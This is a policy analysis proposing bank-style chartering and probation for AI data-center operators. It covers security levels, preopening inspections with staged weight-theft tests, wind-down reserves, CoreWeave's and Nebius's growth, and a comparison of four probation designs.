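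SL5 would also be too restrictive for most neoclouds. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to achieve, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that purpose-built sites for running finished models could reach it with proven technology. Such a site would have limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A neocloud that rents chips to hundreds of customers, each with its own software, could not work that way.

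The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed description of an SL5 building. Visitors would enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. Two cleared people would have to be present in the protected areas at all times, and guards would have to answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores sensitive material. The walls would block radio signals, and no wireless devices would be allowed inside.

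An operator cannot add most of this after building the site. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that take years to plan, including construction and chip features that manufacturers have to design in. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on input from 21 security experts, also finds it simpler and cheaper to build security in from the start. A regulator would therefore have to set the target level before construction, at the equivalent of preliminary approval. If it waited until the preopening inspection, it could only reject an expensive building or lower its standards.

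Existing security certificates would not be enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used standards and found that none was designed for training AI models. For example, they do not adequately cover checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training so they can resume after a breakdown. The foundation suggests adding AI-specific requirements to proven standards rather than starting again.

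The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has begun that work. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that AI data centers still lack established standards. The draft is voluntary and covers only the computing environment, while NIST is addressing the building, power, cooling, supply chain and staff separately. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, government contracts may eventually require the final version, as they have with other NIST publications.

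A review of compute operators should not let an applicant's strengths make up for a weakness, although bank regulators sometimes do. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not compensate for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one route to the weights. An operator with excellent encryption should therefore fail if its loading dock is unlocked.

Many operators would have simpler problems to fix first. ClawBeat's *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026) summarizes early results from the research firm SemiAnalysis's tests, which found that neoclouds' main weakness was ordinary software with known, unpatched flaws. SemiAnalysis has released a tool that checks a cluster's software against a list of known vulnerabilities. A regulator could ask for this scan long before it had inspectors who understood radio shielding.

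### Managers, owners and lenders

A compute regulator could judge the heads of security, export compliance and operations against the particular site they plan to run, as the OCC does with bank managers. From SL3 upward, RAND expects a security team to have experience with state-backed hackers, which someone who had kept a small office network safe might lack. At SL4, RAND also wants the team to have the authority to resist pressure from the rest of the company. An examiner could test this in an interview by asking who decides whether to open on time if the alarms don't work and a large tenant is waiting.

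Checks on ordinary staff are harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, but they are unsure whether private companies can investigate people well enough to keep out foreign agents, and suggest the government may have to help. They would also let a company's own security chief accredit its site. This is practical for a voluntary standard, but a licensing regulator would need someone independent to do it, because a security chief who refuses accreditation delays the employer's revenue.

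RAND proposes vetting investors at SL4. A bank-style rule would cover anyone with at least 10% of the shares, but it could miss the people with the most power over a neocloud. Burch and Margulies note that neoclouds raise most of their money as debt rather than equity. A lender with no shares may have the right to replace the managers or seize the chips after a missed payment. Similarly, Yu notes that control of the capacity in cross-border projects depends on the financing and operating contracts, which are rarely public. The regulator should therefore read the main loan agreements as well as the list of shareholders.

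### The inspection before opening

Inspectors would do the equivalent of a bank's preopening examination after the operator turns on the power, since they can't test the security of chips that are off, but before it accepts tenants' data. The operator could run one hall with test data while it finished the others.

The most useful test would be an attempted theft. Testers could place a dummy model on the system and try to steal it over the network, with an employee's help, or by walking out with a drive. RAND includes attempts to extract weights among its SL4 measures, but a regulator could use a simpler version at SL3. Inspectors could also set off an alarm and time the response.

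Some faults are specific to shared chips. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator does not properly clear a chip's memory, the next tenant may be able to read the previous tenant's data. Inspectors could check for this by running two test tenants on the same chip, one after the other. They should also examine the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls each machine, because an attacker who alters it can keep access even after the operator replaces the disks and reinstalls all other software.

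Inspectors could draw part of their checklist from existing documents. SecurityWeek describes Lava Labs' list of ten risks, which includes tampered firmware, poor separation between tenants and insecure remote-management systems. Nvidia's *Security and Identity Management* contains numbered requirements for AI cloud platforms, such as separating tenants' networks, data and computing. Numbered requirements let an inspector show an operator exactly which one it failed.

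But a regulator should not copy them unchanged. Nvidia requires operators to keep audit logs for at least 30 days. The 2025 export standards were concerned with leaks slow enough to take six months. If an operator noticed such a leak only at the end and had kept only the required 30 days of logs, they would cover about a sixth of the leak.

### Money for a secure shutdown

Unlike a bank, a compute operator has no depositors for its capital to protect, and its lenders can judge the risk and charge for it, so there is little public reason to make it hold 8% or 12% of its assets as capital. It would be more useful to make sure someone keeps the site secure if the operator runs out of money.

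During a shutdown, someone has to pay the guards and keep the alarms and monitoring running. Tenants need time to retrieve their data and weights, and the operator has to delete what remains. Someone must also check that whoever buys the chips is legally allowed to have them, because an unpaid creditor would want to sell quickly to the highest bidder.

Bitcoin mining offers a partial precedent. Core Scientific, which hosted mining machines for other companies, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022 and kept some of the machines running at first. In mid-2023 it ended its agreements with one customer, NFN8, which was left with thousands of working machines it could not immediately use elsewhere, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11*. A neocloud's tenants, by contrast, usually rent the operator's own chips, so their model weights could be stored on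 equipment that a creditor wants to sell.

An operator could meet this risk with a wind-down reserve, calculated as:

reserve = monthly cost of a secure shutdown × number of months it takes

No published source appears to propose such a reserve for compute operators. The reserve should be in cash or something equally safe, because chips are poor security for a promise that matters only if the operator fails. Burch and Margulies write that lenders already discount chips heavily as collateral because chips lose value quickly.

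The reserve also has to be out of creditors' reach. Putting it in a separate subsidiary might not be enough. Compute Law Blog explains that a failed parent company's creditors may argue that a supposedly separate entity was never truly separate. It adds that no court has yet settled how this would work for an AI data center. An irrevocable commitment from an independent bank to pay a named administrator would probably be safer.

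### An invented operator

Suppose a hypothetical company, Larch Compute, plans to open with 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000 by its third year. At 2.25 kilowatts per chip, it would have about 44,000 chips at opening and 444,000 by its third year. If, for illustration, a secure shutdown of the first site takes six months and costs $20 million a month, Larch needs a reserve of $120 million.

The monthly figure of $20 million is not absurdly high. Ionic's lease to Nscale was worth about $1.95 billion over ten and a half years, or $15.5 million a month for 234 megawatts. At that rate, Larch would pay $6.6 million a month in rent for 100 megawatts, before electricity or guards.

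The reserve at 1,000 megawatts depends on how many of the costs grow with the site:

| Power in use | All costs grow with size, six months | Half the opening costs are fixed, six months | Half the opening costs are fixed, nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | $120 million | $120 million | $180 million |
| 300 MW | $360 million | $240 million | $360 million |
| 1,000 MW | $1.2 billion | $660 million | $990 million |

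If Larch never added to its original $120 million, the money would last 18 to 33 days at full size. The regulator should therefore require Larch to add money before each new block of chips opens. If half the opening costs are fixed and a shutdown takes six months, each extra 100 megawatts would require another $60 million.

Larch would not lose this money unless it failed, but if it borrows at 10% and earns 4% on the reserve, holding $120 million costs it $7.2 million a year. That gives Larch a reason to make its shutdown cheaper. It could keep all tenants' weights in one small, well-guarded area, so the rest of the site could close within days. It could also encrypt every stored copy, since destroying the only keys makes the copies unreadable at once.

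Returning data may take longer than deleting it. If Larch's tenants had to retrieve 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) at 100 gigabits a second, the transfer would take 46 days. If the site limited outgoing data to one gigabit a second to slow theft, it would take more than 12 years. Thiergart and colleagues propose that operators move large amounts on encrypted drives instead. Larch's shutdown plan would have to say who provides the drives and who carries them out.

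The regulator could attach four conditions to Larch's approval, following the pattern of the OCC's letter to Erebor:

1. Larch may run up to 100 megawatts of chips and serve only the types of tenant described in its plan. It must obtain written non-objection before going beyond either limit. *Evidence:* meter readings sent directly by the utility, a list of tenants by type, and an inventory of chip serial numbers that inspectors check at random.
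2. Larch may not accept a tenant's unreleased weights until an outside team has tried to steal a dummy model and Larch has fixed every serious weakness it found. *Evidence:* the team's report, which goes to the regulator and Larch at the same time, and the results of a second attempt.
3. Larch must obtain written non-objection before it appoints a head of security or export compliance, or gives any owner or lender the right to direct its operations or seize its chips. *Evidence:* background reports, the share register, and the full text of large loans and leases.
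4. Larch must keep a reserve that covers six months of secure shutdown for all the capacity in use, and increase it before opening more. *Evidence:* a statement directly from the bank that holds the money, and a yearly rehearsal in which Larch returns and deletes a test tenant's data while an outside firm looks for remaining copies.

The review would include the rehearsal because an operator may promise to delete data and then not do it. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the security firm Dragos found several AI providers were breaking promises to keep no customer data. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many AI providers, removed 125 services that had made that promise.

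Power use is weak evidence for the first condition. If Larch secretly sold 2,000 of its 44,000 chips, its power use might fall by less than 5%, which could be mistaken for a week of lower demand. Random checks of serial numbers would be more likely to catch the sale. For operators approved in one country, BIS suggested measuring how long signals take to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that auditors check the chips, including any location-tracking features, for tampering.

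### What depends on tenants and time

Before Larch opened, a regulator could verify its owners, managers, building, chip inventory and reserve. It could also see whether the memory-clearing and theft tests worked on that day. Other parts of the application would depend on customers that had not signed yet:

| Requirement | Before opening | After tenants sign | Only in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
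| Enough power for the planned chips | Yes | | |
| Sound building and access controls | Yes | | |
| Suitable security level | For the expected tenants | For the actual tenants | |
| Customer checks | The procedure | The customers | Whether staff follow the procedure |
| Deletion of data | With test data | | With real data |
| Prompt software updates | The first scan | | Yes |
| Size of the reserve | An estimate | A better estimate | After rehearsals |

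BIS asked for current and potential customers, but a list of potential customers is partly a sales forecast. An operator may also struggle to sign tenants before it is approved, while the regulator wants to know who the tenants are before approving it. Larch could avoid this problem if the regulator approved types of tenant instead of names. The regulator might allow companies running publicly available models at opening, and require a further security test before Larch accepted its first developer of advanced models.

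The blog Interconnected compares cloud companies with banks only on customer checks. It argues that who the customer is matters more than how much compute it uses, and that an unknown customer who suddenly starts using AI chips should trigger a report. All of Larch's customers would be unknown in its first month, so the regulator would learn little from reports on all of them. The regulator would do better to review how Larch investigated its first ten customers.

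Passing the inspection would also prove less than passing a similar one in an industry that changes more slowly. Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional audits capture a single moment, while AI data centers change constantly. They recommend designing sites so that monitoring and compliance checks run continuously. Continuous checks would help with software updates and access logs, but the regulator's staff would still have to read the results and act on them.

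### Who should apply?

The firm that controls the chips day to day would apply, but it couldn't meet every requirement alone. At the Ward County site in Texas, for example, Nscale might need permission from Ionic, its landlord, to strengthen the walls, and Microsoft would have to check any customers of its own.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a related three-way "Trust Dilemma" inside the machines. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect its site from malicious code that either might bring in. The Wiley alert notes that the NIST draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on the operator. A charter-style review could do the same and require the operator to obtain written commitments from the others:

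| Firm | In Ward County | What it would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nscale | The application, security staff and reserve |
| Owner of the building | Ionic | Permission for inspections and building work, and access during a shutdown |
| Tenant | Microsoft | Checks on its own customers, and a plan for retrieving its data |
| Lender | Not specified | A promise not to seize or sell chips before their data is deleted and the buyer is checked |

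BIS took a step in this direction by requiring any firm that applied on behalf of another to give identifying details for both itself and the firm that would use the chips. That would show who was involved, but it would not bind a landlord to anything.

The landlord's promise of access may be the easiest to overlook. If Nscale stopped paying rent, Ionic might want to lock it out and find another tenant. A full reserve would be of little use if the guards and technicians it paid for could not enter the building.

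According to Measured AI, large tenants sometimes guarantee the debts of the firms beneath them. An operator might offer such a guarantee instead of a reserve. The regulator should check whom the guarantee protects, because one that covers the landlord's rent might keep the building open but would not necessarily pay anyone to delete a smaller tenant's data.

A developer that runs its own cluster would need a smaller reserve, since it has no outside tenants whose data it must return. It would still need the security test and a plan for the chips. If it later wanted to rent out spare capacity, as SpaceX has done, it would first have to raise its reserve and show that it could keep tenants separate.

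## Would probation suit firms that grow as fast as neoclouds?

A new bank's probation normally lasts three years. In the three years after the end of 2022, CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, grew about 85-fold, from a little over 10 megawatts of data center capacity to more than 850. Larch Compute, the invented operator, planned to grow only tenfold by its third year.

### Two neoclouds in numbers

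CoreWeave started in 2017 and launched its cloud service in 2020. The power figures through 2025 come from CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), and most of the revenue figures from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Fortune (2025) gives the revenue for 2022.

| | Active power at end of period | Revenue for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Over 10 MW | $16 million |
| 2023 | Over 70 MW | $229 million |
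| 2024 | Over 360 MW | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | Over 850 MW | $5.1 billion |
| 2026 | Over 1,700 MW (September) | $13 billion to $13.3 billion (forecast) |

The September figure comes from *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), and the forecast comes from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026).

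CoreWeave borrowed most of the money for this growth. It owed $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* (2026), and about $46.9 billion nine months later. Interest cost it $846 million in the third quarter of 2026, four times its operating income.

CoreWeave has also depended on very few customers. Microsoft provided 62% of its revenue in 2024 and 67% in 2025. Future revenue should be more evenly spread. At the end of 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35% of the revenue CoreWeave had under contract, compared with 85% a year earlier, according to *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*.

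Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue rose from $146.1 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Converge Digest, *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract*, 2025) to more than $582 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the investor site Webull. It first aimed to have one gigawatt of power under contract by the end of 2026. In November 2025 it expected 2.5 gigawatts, and by the following summer the target was five. A regulator that had approved the one-gigawatt plan would have been supervising a company with a target five times as large before the plan's first deadline.

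Nebius also relies heavily on two customers. By June 2026, it had more than $45 billion of long-term agreements (S&P Global, 2026). One deal with Meta is worth up to $27 billion and the Microsoft contract at least $17.4 billion, so the two could make up nearly all of the total.

### The bank clock and the building schedule

Set beside the stages of starting a bank, CoreWeave's growth looks like this:

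| Stage for a new bank | Usual length | CoreWeave's growth over a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | 120 days | About 200 MW added in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Raising capital | Up to 12 months | From about 590 MW to over 1,700 MW, September 2025 to September 2026 |
| Probation | 3 years | From over 10 MW to over 850 MW, end of 2022 to end of 2025 |

The 590-megawatt figure is from CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

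Build times vary more for single sites. xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024. A regulator working at the OCC's pace would have issued its first decision two days before the cluster was finished. At Abilene, the Texas site that Crusoe runs for OpenAI, the builders planned to finish 1.2 gigawatts by March 2026, 14 months after the announcement at the White House. Palladium reports that the site may not have full power until mid-2027, although OpenAI already uses part of it.

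Abilene also shows that a data center may not have a clear opening day as a bank does, because a large cluster starts up hall by hall. If probation begins with the first chips, a slow builder could use up much of it before the site is complete. If it begins with the last chips, the operator could hold valuable model weights for two years before probation starts.

### What close supervision could catch

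An inspection before opening is useful, but it can't show how a site will perform when full. CoreWeave has mostly leased its data centers and is only now starting to develop its own, and it warns that some faults in these sites "may only become evident after we have started to fully utilize" the equipment. An inspector who tested one half-empty hall would miss such faults, however careful the operator had been.

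Internal controls can also lag behind growth. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus disclosed "material weaknesses", as Garfinkle (2025) reported. These are gaps in a company's controls large enough for a serious accounting error to go unnoticed. CoreWeave's revenue had just grown more than eightfold in a year. The company also tells investors that if it keeps growing rapidly, its systems and controls "may not prevent or detect all errors, omissions, or fraud". That warning is weak evidence by itself, because lawyers put similar ones in many companies' filings to protect them from lawsuits.

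If a company has trouble keeping track of its invoices, a regulator would reasonably want to check how it keeps track of chips, passwords and visitors, even though accounting controls don't protect model weights. CoreWeave had to disclose the weaknesses in its accounting controls because it was selling shares to the public. A private neocloud could have the same problems without telling anyone but its lenders.

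Probation would also be harder for firms that grow by leasing data centers. CoreWeave (2026) said in a filing that it does not control the operation of the data centers it leases and cannot ensure that their owners' security measures will be sufficient. It had 51 active data centers by June 2026. An operator that adds sites this quickly has to check many landlords and contractors, and a regulator would learn little about its later sites from the first few.

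The best argument for imposing conditions early is that a regulator loses leverage as the operator grows. Before a new site opens, the regulator can ask the operator to fix a flaw and wait until it does. Intrator writes that nine of the ten leading AI model providers rely on CoreWeave. If inspectors found a serious flaw across its network, shutting the network down would interrupt most of the industry. Customers also increasingly pay in advance, which gives them a reason to oppose a shutdown. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave received about $2.1 billion for services it had not yet delivered, and it expected another $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months.

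### When three years is too long or too short

One objection is that, long before its probation ends, a neocloud can become too important to close. CoreWeave grew from 10 megawatts to 360 in two years. A regulator that held its main review at the end of the third year would have reached its conclusions when they were hardest to enforce.

A regulator could answer this by freezing an operator's growth instead of closing its sites. Existing tenants would keep their chips, while the operator could not switch on more until it had fixed the problem. But a freeze is harder on a neocloud than on a bank. Erebor could have stopped growing in the summer of 2026 and still earned interest on its cash, whereas a neocloud may already have borrowed to buy chips it could not use. CoreWeave expects to pay between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in interest in the last quarter of 2026. Its forecasts imply adjusted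 operating income of at most $847 million, so it is counting on new capacity to close the gap. A long freeze could cause the insolvency that a regulator would want to avoid.

The regulator should therefore object before the operator borrows. It can do so because operators contract for power long before they use it. In September 2025, CoreWeave had 2.9 gigawatts under contract and was using about 0.6. A year later it was using 1.7, so about half of the capacity unused in 2025 was still unused. If an operator had to report each site when it signed for the power, the regulator would often have a year or more to review it.

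A three-year probation can also be too short. If CoreWeave's had begun when it launched its cloud in 2020, it would have ended in 2023, when the company had about 4% of its current capacity. Examiners would have stopped watching it closely just before it became a major firm. Three years can be too short for new banks too, since most of their failures come later, but a bank does not usually grow 20-fold after its probation ends.

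### Old companies with new sites

Probation based on a firm's age would also exempt the hyperscalers, which are all older than any plausible probation period. A new gigawatt site run by Microsoft or Google could hold model weights worth more than those at all the small neoclouds combined, and its guards, contractors and network would be as new as a startup's.

A company's age still matters, because an established company has a security team that has dealt with real attacks and the money to shut a site down properly. A regulator could judge those strengths once for the whole company. It would still have to test each building, because a good record in Virginia does not prove that the alarms work in Texas.

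It would therefore make sense to split the review. New companies would need approval for their managers, their owners and the money set aside for a shutdown, and would then be supervised more closely. Every very large site, whoever owned it, would have to pass the same physical inspection and withstand the same staged theft attempt.

### What a delay would cost

Delays favor companies that are already open. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave brought in $3.66 billion of revenue from an average of about 1,600 active megawatts, or roughly $230 million per 100 megawatts. At that rate, a company with 100 megawatts standing idle for 120 days while a regulator decided would miss about $300 million of revenue.

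A hyperscaler would lose revenue too, but it could wait more easily. Global Data Center Hub points out that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centers from their own cash flow, while neoclouds need outside funding. CoreWeave pays an average of 7.9% a year on its debt. A neocloud that borrowed $3 billion at that rate would pay about $78 million in interest over the same 120 days. It might also break its promises to tenants who had paid in advance.

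But the delay costs this much only if the chips are otherwise ready to run. Large projects already run late for other reasons. Abilene may finish more than a year behind schedule, and CoreWeave announced in November 2025 that an outside developer would deliver some of its data centers late. A review that ran alongside construction would not delay a project like Abilene any further, though it could delay a builder as fast as xAI.

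The regulator's deadlines would matter as much as its standards. A compute regulator could copy the OCC's automatic approvals for established bank groups and apply them to an operator's second and later sites, if those sites used an already approved design. The first approval would then be the main obstacle, so most of the burden would still fall on new firms. Economists disagree about how much regulation contributed to the shortage of new banks after 2009, and nobody has enough evidence to predict how it would affect neoclouds.

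### Building abroad or behind a partner

An operator might avoid probation by building in another country. CoreWeave has 4.6 gigawatts under contract, of which more than 1.3 are outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain. American companies are already largely exempt from export licensing for advanced chips in Indonesia. A strict domestic rule could therefore push some construction there unless the government limited the exemption to operators with domestic approval.

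Moving a data center project abroad is harder than getting permission to move it. Yu describes a $1 billion data center in Kenya, involving Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi company G42, that stalled over disagreements about payment guarantees and power needs. Global Data Center Hub expects grid connections, transmission lines and permits in India and Indonesia to be harder to obtain than a contract for power. An operator that could finish a data center in Texas in 14 months would be unlikely to start again in Asia to avoid a four-month review.

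The Gulf is a more realistic alternative. The United Arab Emirates has easier access to American chips, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and plenty of money. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026. But the United States could require the Emirati companies on its approved list to meet the same standards as operators at home.

A new firm could also stay in the country and let an established partner apply. Lenders already rely on such partners. Crusoe was able to borrow $9.4 billion to build at Abilene because Oracle was to own the cluster and OpenAI was to use it. Oracle's involvement makes lenders more confident of being repaid, but it should not reassure an inspector about security if a much younger company hires the guards. The regulator would have to apply its conditions to the firm that controls the chips from day to day, even if another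 firm had applied. For its own record to count, the partner could promise in writing to take over the site if the younger firm failed to run it properly.

### No deposits to insure

A compute operator would get nothing from a charter comparable to a bank's deposit insurance, and CoreWeave has grown quickly without either.

Lenders seem unlikely to charge an operator less just for having a license. Some of CoreWeave's bonds recently yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), while Dina reports that early talks on a loan tied to customer contracts pointed to a rate between 7% and 7.5%. The difference reflects whether customers have promised to pay. A license might lower rates indirectly by helping an operator win such customers, for example if AI developers or government agencies would store unreleased models only with approved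 operators.

The government could offer other benefits, such as faster export approvals or access to federal contracts. These would work best in a voluntary scheme. But the operators that most need checking, such as shell companies set up to serve barred users, would not join one to get federal contracts.

But a government doesn't need to reward everyone it regulates. States require trucking firms to use licensed drivers because a bad driver can kill strangers, and nobody expects the firms to get cheap loans in return. The same reasoning supports compulsory rules to prevent theft of model weights and diversion of chips, which also threaten outsiders, but it supports rules on profits or capital much less.

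### Is licensing AI futile anyway?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that requiring licenses to develop powerful models is neither a feasible nor an effective way to deal with AI's risks. Malicious developers could ignore the requirement, and more people can afford to train such models as the cost falls. Stopping them would take surveillance of data centers and unprecedented international cooperation. Licenses would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so a flaw in one model could affect many products built on it.

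The feasibility argument is weaker against a license for large data centers. Someone can copy a model onto a drive or train a small one in a rented office, but a 100-megawatt cluster needs a substation, a cooling plant and a contract with a utility. There are also far fewer such clusters than people who write AI software. A government could find nearly all the large operators within its borders without foreign help.

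Whether a license would work depends on the harm. A license could make weights harder to steal from a large site, but it would not stop a criminal from running a model that anyone can download. It would also miss clusters below its size limit, which become more capable as chips and training methods improve. If the government kept the limit at 100 megawatts for ten years, it would exempt increasingly dangerous work. If it lowered the limit each year, it would have to license more firms and would begin to face the enforcement problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

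Their worry about concentration applies fully to neoclouds. If probation drove small neoclouds out of business, AI developers would keep their model weights with fewer operators, and a thief who broke into one could steal more. But the remaining operators might be better at keeping thieves out. Whether probation would reduce the overall risk depends on how poor security is at the weakest neoclouds, and SemiAnalysis's early tests suggest that it is quite poor at some.

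### Four ways to design probation

The government could tie the conditions to time, size or events, or make the license itself temporary. All four designs below begin with the same review before the firm opens, but differ in what happens next. The numbers are only illustrations.

**Fixed years.** Larch would be on probation for three years after it switched on its first chips. This rule is easy to understand, and Larch could tell its lenders exactly when the conditions would end. It gives inspectors time to notice a sham operator or a careless security team. But the rule would have released CoreWeave from probation in 2023. It also creates a market for old shell companies, because a buyer could take over a small operator that had finished its three years and expand it without further review. The Change in Bank Control Act makes it harder to avoid review this way with banks.

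**Capacity steps.** Larch would need written non-objection each time its capacity reached a new level. If the regulator required it for every 100 megawatts, CoreWeave would have needed 17 approvals to reach its present size, and in the third quarter of 2026 it would have needed one about every six weeks. It would be more practical to require approval each time capacity doubled, at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 megawatts. The number of reviews would then be

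reviews = 1 + log₂(capacity ÷ 100), rounded down

This gives five for CoreWeave's 1,700 megawatts. The first two would have fallen in 2024, the next two in 2025 and the fifth in the summer of 2026.

Even these reviews could come too close together. CoreWeave's capacity doubled about every five months in 2024, so a 120-day review of one step would have ended shortly before the next was due. By 2025 it was doubling about every ten months. The regulator could review two steps at once for a fast-growing firm if the firm had already hired the security staff for the larger size.

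Requiring approval at each doubling of capacity also constrains an operator less as it grows. After 1,600 megawatts, CoreWeave would not need another approval until 3,200, and a hyperscaler with ten gigawatts could add a one-gigawatt site without coming close to the next approval threshold. The regulator would need a second rule for any single site above, say, 500 megawatts. It would also have to count related companies' capacity together, or Larch could split into five companies that each stay below 100 megawatts.

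The regulator would also tighten Larch's conditions when certain events changed its risks. One trigger would be Larch's first tenant that trains an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). A thief can copy such a model from a small site as easily as from a large one, so this trigger would catch a danger that capacity steps miss. Larch might not know about the training, because a tenant such as Microsoft may rent the capacity on to others. The tenant would therefore have to promise to tell Larch and the regulator before any frontier training began.

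A change of control would be another trigger. In 2026 MGX joined two other investors in buying Aligned Data Centers, at a value of roughly $40 billion including debt. Aligned was no younger the next day and had no more megawatts, so neither a clock nor a capacity limit would have registered the sale. (The same rule should cover landlords if they control the doors.)

The regulator should check voting power as well as share ownership, and read funding contracts for any rights that come with the money. CoreWeave has several classes of stock, which concentrate the votes in its founders' hands, so a buyer could gain control with a fairly small share of the company. Customers can gain influence too. Wheatley reports that CoreWeave expects prepayments from customers and money from hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of its capital needs in 2027.

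Under a provisional license, Larch's permission to operate would expire after 18 months unless the regulator made it permanent. That would put pressure on Larch to produce evidence, whereas the other designs leave the regulator to prove that something is wrong. It would work well against a small, evasive operator that kept missing deadlines. The threat of expiry would not be credible against a large operator, because the regulator would be reluctant to switch off hundreds of megawatts of computing that hospitals or leading AI developers depended on.

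A license that could expire after 18 months would also worry lenders. Meta's 2025 order with CoreWeave runs through December 2031, and OpenAI's through May 2031. A bank that lends against contracts like these would charge more if the borrower could lose its license years before the contracts end, particularly if the regulator's own backlog might be the cause. Lenders would worry less if an expired license stopped Larch only from adding tenants and chips, and if the license continued automatically when the regulator was late.

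The designs would have different results in the same cases:

| Case and main harm | Fixed three years | Capacity steps | Event triggers | Provisional license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sham 20 MW operator serves barred users from its first week (diversion) | Likely to catch it | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it by the 18th month, if inspectors look |
| A startup reaches 1,000 MW in a year (theft, dependence) | Watch it, but with conditions written for a small firm | Catch it | Catch it only if its tenants or owners change | Catch it on paper, with a threat that is hard to carry out |
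| A firm stays small for three years, then grows 20-fold (theft) | Miss it | Catch it | Catch it only if its tenants or owners change | Miss it |
| A four-year-old, 20 MW operator takes in its first unreleased frontier model (theft) | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it | Miss it |
| A hyperscaler opens a 1,000 MW site (theft) | Miss it | Catch it only with a limit for single sites | Miss it | Miss it |
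| An established operator gets a new owner (diversion, foreign influence) | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it | Miss it |
| A six-year-old operator stops growing and runs out of cash (insolvency) | Miss it | Miss it | Miss it unless a missed payment is a trigger | Miss it |

Capacity steps and event triggers complement each other best. Together they would catch five of the seven cases, if the steps included a limit for single sites. They would miss the sham operator, which stays small and has no reason to report an event, so a short fixed period of unannounced inspections would still be useful for every new firm. One year might be enough, because someone who sets up a company to divert chips has little reason to wait. An automatic expiry adds less, and helps mainly with small operators whose closure would hurt few people.

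None of the designs does much about a dangerous tenant at a well-run site, which remains a job for customer checks and monitoring.

Insolvency needs its own trigger. An operator's lenders usually learn of trouble first, when the operator misses a payment or asks for more time, so the regulator could require loan agreements to oblige lenders to notify it. That warning might come only weeks before a bankruptcy filing, too late for the operator to start saving for a secure shutdown. Larch would therefore have to build up its reserve while it was still growing and investors were still willing to pay for the reserve.
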